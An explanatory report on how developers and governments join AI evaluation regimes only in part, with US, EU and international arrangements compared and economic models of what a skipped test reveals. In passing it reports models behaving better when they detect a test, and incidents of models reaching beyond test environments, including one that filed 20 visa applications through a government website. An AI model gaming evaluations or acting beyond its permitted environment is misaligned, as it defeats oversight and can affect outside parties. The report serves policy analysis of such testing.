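# Partial participation in shared AI evaluation regimes, and pooled versus private testing

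## What is a shared evaluation regime, and what does it mean to join only part of one?

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which evaluators give an AI system a set of tasks and score what it does, to judge what it can do or how it tends to behave. A shared evaluation regime is a standing arrangement under which several developers or governments test AI systems by common rules. Participation is partial when a developer or government joins the regime for some tests, models or reporting duties but not others.

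Partial participation is easy in AI because joining is mostly voluntary. No law requires developers to accept outside evaluation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the newer arrangements rely on promises. For example, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six American companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

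### How an evaluation works and who runs it

The *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model", and a testing run as the set of evaluations that someone carries out on one or more models. (The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union.) Many people call a single evaluation a benchmark or a test. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model can answer graduate-level science questions. Others measure propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as lying to its user.

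*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the main testing methods of the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the cheapest, the model answers a set of questions, and a second AI model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. In agent tests, evaluators give the model software tools and a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists may also probe the model by hand for dangerous help that it ought to refuse. In human uplift studies, researchers compare people who have the AI with people who have only existing tools like internet search. The automated tests take a few days, while full expert probing and human studies can take several weeks.

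Developers use evaluation results to decide what to do with a model. If it is very good at hacking, they may make it refuse hacking requests from the public. If it lies or does things nobody asked it to do, they may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

Developers do much of this testing in-house. They also bring in outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says such outside work is meant to confirm a developer's claims, add independence and supplement the developer's expertise. Governments test too, partly because they know things about national security threats that companies do not. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

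None of these parties can certify that a model is safe. In its first year, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for that, and researchers were still telling NPR in 2026 that test results often fail to predict how a system behaves in the real world.

### What sharing adds

A developer that tests alone chooses its own tests and conditions and decides how much to report about them. This makes it hard for readers to compare results between companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

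Test conditions also differ. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model before its release. SecureBio got four, NPR reported, and it also narrowed the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A low score after four days is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a low score after twenty, because a shorter test is more likely to miss abilities the model has.

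A shared regime fixes the tests, the conditions and the reporting for every member. A small working example is the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that the US standards agency NIST launched in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), organisations with suitable data contribute a dataset and a task, developers contribute models, and NIST runs the models on the same data with the same metrics and scoring. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far: controlling quantum dots, curating human genome variants, and recognising public safety emergencies in images. These are very different from tests for bioweapons risks or deception, and NIST started with results from a single model, but a safety regime would need similar arrangements. A pooled test is one that the members hold in common, directly or through a custodian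 such as NIST, and that is run on every participant on the same terms.

Evaluators can test models on "the same terms" while wording the prompts differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but it allows more flexibility in prompts and settings. If the aim is to learn the most that a model can do, a prompt that works badly on that model reveals little, and evaluators may need to adapt it.

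Common reporting allows attribution, which means tying a result to a named developer, model version and test set-up. The Network wants evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact code and all the settings. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* has a similar list that adds the tools the model could use, the resources available and the checks evaluators ran on their own results. Two scores on the same test may differ because of the set-up alone, and readers can't tell without these details.

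### The ways of joining in part

Every regime has some developers and governments that never join. The US government's agreements on testing before release, for example, cover five American companies. A developer can participate fully in a regime that is narrow. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an American framework for testing hacking abilities. A developer that takes every test in that framework participates fully, even if no one learns much about what its model can do in biology.

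Those who do join may take only some of the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows a similar pattern in public benchmarks, which are not a formal regime. It lists which results developers reported for seven leading models. Nearly all of them reported results on the well-known capability tests. On nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour, most results are missing, and only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, has results on more than two. Stanford HAI warns against reading the gaps as neglect, since the companies also test internally and rarely disclose that work in a comparable form.

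A developer also chooses which model, or which version of it, to submit. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) counted 27 versions that Meta tested there privately before it released Llama 4. It also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. Arena has since tightened its rules. As of April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that a model submitted before release is the one it intends to release, and Arena delists the model if the two differ.

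Taking a test and reporting the result are separate decisions. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a 2025 arrangement between the private company and the US AI Safety Institute. A developer could have Scale test its model and then choose whether the institute would see the results. Developers also vary widely in what they commit to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on the transparency of their evaluation results, and the scores ranged from 0% to 77%.

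The most troublesome choice is probably withdrawal after seeing a result. A developer that publishes some results and withholds others once it knows them is reporting selectively. Singh and colleagues argue that this pushed scores on Chatbot Arena upwards, because a few companies could test many versions and keep the best. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, denied favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, answering that any company could submit as many private versions as capacity allowed and that it had always published results only for publicly available models. This reasonably answers the complaint about unequal access, but developers can still select which scores appear, since one that decides not to release a weak version also keeps its score off the leaderboard.

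An outsider can infer more or less from a gap depending on when the developer opted out, because a developer that withdraws after a test knows how its model did, while one that declines in advance may not. Some gaps are only partial. For example, SecureBio assessed OpenAI's model, but with a smaller test than it had planned.

### What "pooled" and "private" describe

People use "pooled" and "private" loosely to describe a test's content, how it is run, or its results. An arrangement can be private in any one of these respects and open in the others.

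A test's content is private when it stays with the party that wrote it. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its in-house tests on the other's publicly released models, looking for behaviour such as sycophancy and willingness to support misuse. Both published their findings, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025). Each test belonged to one company, but the public could learn that the tests had been run and how each model had behaved.

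Chatbot Arena shows the opposite combination. The test was pooled, in that the same voting public judged everyone's models, but many of the runs were private. A run is private if only the developer and its evaluator know about it and its result, whether or not the test is pooled. Meta's runs of 27 model versions were private until researchers uncovered them.

A pooled result is combined with other participants' results before any outsider sees it. Suppose a custodian runs a hacking test on five publicly named models and then announces only that two of them crossed a danger threshold. Outsiders know who took part but not whose models crossed the threshold. In AITE, by contrast, NIST posts each result under the name of the organisation that submitted the model.

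Pooled tests can also be mistaken for private ones when their data is secret. NIST hides the AITE test data from developers because a model that has trained on the questions can score higher than its ability warrants. The tests are still pooled, since NIST holds them for everyone and runs them on the same terms.

### Five developers and four tests

In a hypothetical regime, five developers, A to E, each submit one model to a custodian, which holds four pooled tests. The biology test measures whether a model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. In the hacking test, the model tries to break into practice computer systems, and in the autonomy test, it works through long tasks without human help. The deception test measures a propensity, namely how often the model misleads people, including by behaving better when it detects a test. The custodian publishes every result under the developer's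 name. Developer E takes the biology and hacking tests and declines the other two in advance.

| Developer | Biology | Hacking | Autonomy | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | taken | taken | taken | taken |
| B | taken | taken | taken | taken |
| C | taken | taken | taken | taken |
| D | taken | taken | taken | taken |
| E | taken | taken | skipped | skipped |

This participation table is a public list of who took, skipped or withdrew from each test, without any scores. Eighteen of its twenty cells are full, and the question is how the two empty cells affect the value of the rest.

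On one view, E's two missing results do little harm, because they affect only comparisons that involve E. A's deception score is as accurate as it was before E declined, and so is every comparison among A, B, C and D. With all five developers present, each test allows ten comparisons between pairs of models, or forty over the four tests. With E missing from two tests, thirty-two remain. Leaving a tenth of the cells empty therefore removes eight comparisons, a fifth of the total. If the regime had required all four tests or none, and E had declined to join, only twenty-four would remain.

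Counting comparisons helps a reader who wants to know which of two models is safer. A reader who wants to know whether *any* of the five models is dangerously deceptive is worse off, because four reassuring results cannot answer that question if the fifth model was not tested. Some people fill the gap with an estimate. In the main comparison table of *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI safety testing, 13 of the 70 base cells are estimates, and the survey presents the table as an illustration, not a ranking.

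E's partial participation also affects the other four developers, which have spent staff time on the autonomy and deception tests and risked embarrassing results under their own names. If E faces no consequences for skipping both tests, A may question why it should take the deception test next year, and cells that are full today could become empty. But a rule strict enough to prevent this might drive E out altogether, and the regime would then lose E's biology and hacking results.

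## Can developers and governments take part in only some tests today?

Yes. None of the main American, European or international arrangements requires developers to take a common set of tests, and most let a developer decline every test. As of early December 2026, the voluntary arrangements carry no formal penalty for refusing, though a developer that refuses may face political trouble.

Some of these arrangements don't require any particular test. A company that promises to allow outside testing can keep its promise with whatever tests it and its evaluator choose, so a list of signatories is weak evidence of what anyone has measured.

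### The CAISI agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models for national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

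The agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. A model that refuses hacking requests may do badly on a hacking test even if it is very good at hacking, so evaluators learn more from a version that doesn't refuse. But "frequently" doesn't mean always, so one CAISI partner could submit an unrestricted model while another submits only the version that the public will get.

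The Next Web reported in May 2026 that the companies may withdraw from the agreements at any time and that CAISI has no power to block a release. NIST's announcement contains nothing on withdrawal, so that point rests on the press account. If the account is right, a company that found a dangerous ability in its model could legally withhold the model from CAISI and release it anyway.

CAISI's leverage is political. In The Next Web's reading, companies take part partly to show that they can cooperate without a law. But the threat of a law is weak while the administration prefers light regulation. The government can hurt a company in other ways. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. That dispute was not about testing, but a developer considering leaving its CAISI agreement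 would probably remember it.

The government sees the results, and developers get feedback they can use to improve their products. The public gets only the total number of evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell which of the five companies took part in which tests. Some gaps in participation may also arise because CAISI has fewer than 200 staff and cannot test everything.

### The 2026 executive order and its hacking tests

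On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), that created a second, narrower route. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

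The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's text does not link these steps, so a developer could ask whether its model is covered, learn that it is, and then decline to hand it over for longer study. If a developer never asks, the government may not know whether that developer's unreleased model is covered. The framework may link the steps, but the government has kept the framework's text confidential.

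In the order, the 30-day period comes before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Press reports often describe it as a review before public release, which can come much later. Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 and was still limiting it to selected partners in June, when it added another 150 organisations, as Newsday (2026) reported. For a model released this way, the government's 30 days would end before the first partner got access, and the public might wait months longer.

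Thirty days is also a maximum. It includes about 21 working days, and evaluators often need 20, according to AEF-1. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that the administration had earlier considered a 90-day review.

The framework does not cover biology, autonomy or deception. When Trump signed the order, the White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, only creating a way for developers to share models with advanced hacking abilities. Within this field, the classified benchmark is the closest thing in current American practice to a pooled test of a dangerous ability. Outsiders cannot check whether the government runs it on the same terms for everyone.

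The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the beginning of August and then arranged to brief companies on it. Semafor reported on the day of the briefing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. It also noted that companies left out of the briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to opt in, since they would not have read what they were volunteering for.

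The framework was still secret on 10 September and appears to have remained so. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even reveal whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily announced that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Tests under the framework are therefore private by default, though developers can choose to make them public.

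Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the framework. They accepted that parts of it might have to stay secret, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. This seems right for decisions about joining, because a small developer can hardly choose which parts of a regime to accept without knowing what they are.

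The order rules out any mandatory licence or government approval before release. But Mondaq's commentary suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about the discretion it leaves to the NSA director. He told the Associated Press that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. If he is right, joining also has risks, and a developer may have reasons to stay out that are unrelated to how its model would score.

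### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The accord has four layers of checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour for risks, including hacking, biological and chemical ones. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

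None of this commits a company to a named test. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring works as intended without measuring how well its model can hack. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord also doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Two companies could therefore give their auditors quite different jobs and both comply with the accord.

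The auditors' findings go to the board committee, and press accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish them. The accord also has no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while its text leaves open turning the four steps into law later.

The companies have since accepted some dates. Besides the end-of-December deadline for hiring auditors, they committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. These dates will make it easier for outsiders to notice a company that falls behind, although Reuters mentions no consequence for one that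 does.

The administration has been stricter about reporting. Its AI task force announced in October that companies are obliged to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The announcement followed Anthropic's admission that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website during testing. But the task force specified no penalties, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). About a week later it was still considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), so the legal position is unclear. The task force's recommendations are due at the start of February 2027.

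A duty to report incidents without a duty to test could make some developers look safer simply because they test less. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and a developer that tests less will probably have fewer such incidents to report.

### Governments that test together, and one that stopped

Governments can also choose which tests to join. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has held three joint exercises, in which its members' institutes test the same models together to improve their methods. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in November 2024, according to a US Commerce Department announcement at the time.

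The United States is the only one of the Network's ten members missing from the published lists of participants for the other two exercises. The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names the same nine participants for the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents.

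*International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how participants in the third exercise divided the work. One half examined whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud. France and Kenya wrote new tasks for it, and six countries translated the material and judged the results in their own languages. The other half covered hacking. The United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran those tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts without running any.

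This kind of partial participation did little harm. The three institutes that ran the hacking tests agreed on a baseline of ten attempts at each task and the same limit on how much text a model could process. Each institute then varied different settings, such as the number of attempts or the tools available. If one had dropped out, the exercise would have lost some of the variations, but the others' results would still have been usable. Losing a developer can do more harm than losing a government's staff and languages, because the exercise may lose access to the model that people are worried about.

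The institutes published the results without naming the models. In the tests on leaks and fraud, the highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for "Model A" and about 35% for "Model B". Readers can see that neither agent was very safe, but not which developer should fix it. The exercise could go ahead without any developer accepting public embarrassment. The two models in the hacking tests didn't even require their developers' agreement, because they were open-source and anyone could download and run them.

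Evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and a government can discourage that cooperation. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, and that it had now reversed this decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, repeated the report but had no immediate comment from the administration or the two companies, so the details depend on one newspaper. If the report is accurate, a developer might have skipped the British tests during that period because of the administration's request. The reversal allows developers to share their models again but doesn't require them to.

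Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed a newer international agreement, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, in November 2026, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to permit "some independent testing" of their models and to give early warning of dangers.

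The Paris Call's promise to allow outside testing applies only "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A signatory can therefore exclude a model or a type of test and still argue that it has kept its promise. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the declaration. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, though they still can.

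### The EU code, which companies can sign by chapter

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) in the European market. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they meet these duties. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to the most advanced models.

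A company may sign some chapters of the code and not others. When the European Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission said xAI would have to show in other ways that it met the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, objected that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

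A company that refuses the code is still bound by the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It loses a convenient way to demonstrate compliance. By contrast, no legal duty underlies a CAISI test, so a company that skips one has no such obligation. xAI's missing signatures and Meta's refusal are therefore weak evidence of how their models would perform on a safety test.

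A signatory to the safety chapter agrees to assess the serious risks from its models, evaluate them, and report to the EU's AI Office. The code also generally calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a new model is similar to one already shown to be safe. But no custodian holds a common test for all signatories, so two companies can both follow the chapter while using different tests. The full reports go to the AI Office, while the public may get only a summary.

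### The industry's planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which first reported the plan in September. The companies had originally wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order on it did not get enough support inside the administration.

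The planned authority is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The plan is somewhat weaker than this comparison suggests. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. The new authority would have neither compulsory membership nor government supervision, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its rules.

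The fullest account of the authority's scope is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting. The authority would support testing by outsiders before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and work out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. Its planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself. Some wanted it to add to CAISI's tests because they doubted CAISI had the resources to keep up.

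The planners had not settled the membership rules either. The authority would set the standards that determine which models need evaluation. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to entry, with the largest companies writing rules that their competitors have little say in.

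That worry is reasonable, but the opposite problem may be more serious for a testing regime. If the new authority cannot require membership, it may test mainly the companies that already wanted testing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the earlier plan for a joint public and private regulator.

### How the arrangements compare

A company can join some arrangements and stay out of others. Meta signed the White House accord but refused the EU code, has not signed the Paris Call and is not among CAISI's five partners. Google joined the accord and has an agreement with CAISI, but did not sign the Paris Call. xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU code and has agreed to testing by CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have joined nearly every arrangement, and in 2025 they also tested each other's models.

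| Arrangement | Who may join | What a participant may leave out | Who sees the results | What follows from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Developers that reach an agreement with CAISI; five so far | Reportedly anything, since a company may withdraw at any time | The US government and the developer | No legal penalty; possible political pressure |
| June 2026 framework | AI developers, though the terms are secret | Possibly any step; only hacking is in scope | The government and the developer, unless one of them publishes | No legal penalty; possible scrutiny |
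| White House accord | Six companies have signed | Any particular test | The company's board committee | No penalty |
| Joint testing exercises | Members of the International Network | A whole exercise, or any part of the work | The public, without the models' names | None known |
| Paris Call | Countries and companies | Testing that a signatory considers inappropriate | Not specified in detail | No clear enforcement |
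| EU code of practice | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Any chapter, but not the legal duties behind it | The EU's AI Office; perhaps a public summary | The company must show compliance with the law in another way |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are founding it | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

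## What can be inferred when a developer skips a test?

A skipped test is strong evidence of a bad result only if readers know that the developer has a result and could have published it with little downside. Economists have studied this kind of silence since about 1980, mostly in companies that know more than their customers or investors do. Their models show how silence can come to imply bad news, and why silence is much harder to interpret when developers are allowed to skip tests.

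### The unravelling argument

Suppose five developers run their models through a deception test scored from 0 to 100, where higher means more honest. The models score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each developer may publish its score or say nothing. Readers know the five scores but not which developer got which.

Suppose five developers have scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If nobody publishes, readers will assume that each developer has the average score, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 would look better if they published, so they do. Readers then assume that a silent developer has the average of the remaining scores, 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That lowers the average to 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 has no reason to publish, and readers can infer its score from its silence.

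Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have truthfully promised "at least three". By the same logic, a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six. If a developer reports only that its model scored "above 40", the model probably didn't score 80.

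The seller in this example has no competitors, so unravelling doesn't depend on rivals publishing first. The pressure to disclose comes from buyers who assume the worst that is consistent with what they have heard, and a developer with a unique model would face it too.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them, but he cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman does best by revealing everything relevant.

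The salesman can always reveal all his data, so he never has to accept a judgement worse than the truth. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives doesn't overrate products on average. Since the buyer also never underrates a product, he cannot overrate any individual product.

If this worked for AI tests, a shared regime could let developers choose which results to publish. It would need a rule against lying, but requiring them to publish would add nothing.

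### What has to be true for it to work

The argument assumes that disclosure is free and truthful, that everyone knows the developer has a result, and that the audience draws the right inference.

A shared regime can probably get truthful disclosure, since a custodian that runs the test also knows the score. Scores are also specific, which makes them easier to verify. Grossman contrasts checkable facts, such as a diamond's weight, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's claim to have released "our most honest model yet" is also too vague to verify.

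The other assumptions are harder to satisfy. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests dropping this assumption by making it uncertain how much data the salesman has, but he doesn't explore that case.

He does examine the case where the buyer can absorb only some of the data. The salesman reports his most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Suppose a developer has results from 20 comparable tests and a launch announcement with room for five. A sceptical reader would assume that the other fifteen were no better than the weakest of the five, but still wouldn't know whether they were slightly worse or terrible.

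### When publishing is costly

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simple version of the model. A company publishes only if its result beats the audience's reading of silence by more than the cost. There is therefore a cut-off score, T, at which publishing and staying silent are equally attractive. If c is the cost, measured in points, then:

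T − c = the average score below T

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, publishing has a cost worth c points, and developers scoring below a threshold T stay silent. Readers rate silent developers at the average score below T, which is T/2. A developer scoring exactly T therefore gains T/2 by publishing, and this gain must equal the cost, so T = 2c. If the cost is worth 10 points, developers scoring below 20 stay silent, and readers correctly estimate their average score as 10. If it is worth 50 points or more, nobody publishes, and readers learn nothing about a developer's score from its silence.

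Disclosing a result might require expensive verification, tell competitors something useful or, in AI, create a security risk. Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that it treats the burden of disclosure as the same however good or bad the result. This matters here because a detailed account of how an AI model helped with a pathogen is most hazardous when the model helped a great deal. Developers would then have the best excuse for withholding the results that outsiders most need to know. The excuse is weaker for the score alone, which a developer can usually publish without the details.

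It may also be unclear which results count as good news. A high score on a hacking test might impress customers but alarm a government that could restrict the model. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news can prompt another party to act against the company, and in some equilibria the company publishes only moderate results. If AI developers behave this way, a missing hacking score could belong to a very weak model or a very strong one, so it is no longer clear what assuming the worst would mean.

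### When readers don't know whether a result exists

The more important failure for partial participation is the one in Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Dye asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One answer is that shareholders may not know whether the manager has any information. In Smith's version of the model, a manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none.

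Suppose that scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each developer has a 50% chance of having no result, regardless of how good its model is. Publishing is free and readers are fully rational.

Readers who see silence must average over two groups. Half of all developers have no result, and their models would score 50 on average. The others that stay silent have scores below the cut-off T. They make up T/100 of the tested half, and their average score is T/2. At the cut-off, a developer's own score equals the readers' estimate for a silent developer:

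T = (½ × 50 + ½ × T/100 × T/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × T/100)

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 41.4. Every tested developer whose model scores below about 41 stays silent, and readers treat the model as if it had scored 41.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 500 have no test result. Of the other 500, about 293 publish their scores and 207 hide scores that average about 21. Readers see 707 silent developers and rate them all at 41. This overrates the 207 by about 21 points on average and underrates the 500 untested developers, whose models deserve an average of 50. Untested developers therefore have a good reason to want a way to prove that they have no result to hide.

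The cut-off depends on how common it is to have no result:

| Chance that a developer has no result | Cut-off, and how readers rate silence | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Nobody needs to hide |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

When almost every developer has tested its model, one that reports no result is probably hiding a poor one, and readers rate it very low. As untested models become more common, silence looks less suspicious, so a larger share of the tested developers can withhold their results. When 90% of models are untested, a tested developer with a below-average score loses almost nothing by staying silent.

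Making a test optional lets members hide bad results, even if nobody intended that. If a regime requires every member to take its deception test, and readers know that every member did, a missing score means the member withheld its result, which is strong evidence of a bad one. If the test is optional, some members will skip it for ordinary reasons, and a member that did badly can withhold its score and appear to have skipped the test too, unless someone reveals who was tested.

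Readers should be more suspicious of a missing score if developers skip tests that they expect to fail. If the untested models would score only 30 on average instead of 50, with everything else in the example unchanged, the cut-off falls from 41 to about 26. A missing score then suggests a weaker model, but a quarter of the tested developers can still withhold low scores and pass as untested.

How well skipping a test hides a bad result also depends on how much private testing a developer does. Developer E in the earlier example declined the deception test in advance, so it had no official score to conceal. But it may have run a similar test in-house and disliked the result. A custodian's record could prove that E never took the pooled test, but not that E had no idea how its model would do.

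### Whether audiences are sceptical enough

All of this assumes that readers reason well about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it. A receiver then chose an action, knowing only what the sender had disclosed. The researchers also asked both players what they believed, which let them compare the players' choices with their expectations.

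Unravelling was incomplete, as senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, so staying silent seems to have been a reasonable choice for senders.

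Unravelling can stop early if even a modest share of readers don't treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose, with the same five scores, that 40% of readers always assume a silent developer has the average score of 50, while the rest reason correctly. Once the top three developers have published, the readers who reason correctly expect a silent developer to have scored 20. The average estimate across all readers is then 32, so the developer with 30 is better off staying silent. In this example, the process stops early whenever more than a third of readers assume silence means an average score.

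The finding about feedback is discouraging for AI. People playing a game can quickly learn what silence meant in the last round, but readers of an AI company's test reports may never find out what a missing score was, or may find out only after the company has replaced the model. A VoxEU column on the experiment recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence". A short warning beside a missing score might help, though the experiment didn't test that.

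Evidence from real companies is more mixed. Smith cites a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina that found managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and times. The researchers attribute this to a wish to protect proprietary information. Listeners may well know the manager has the answer, so such a refusal resembles Verrecchia's costly disclosure more than Dye's uncertainty.

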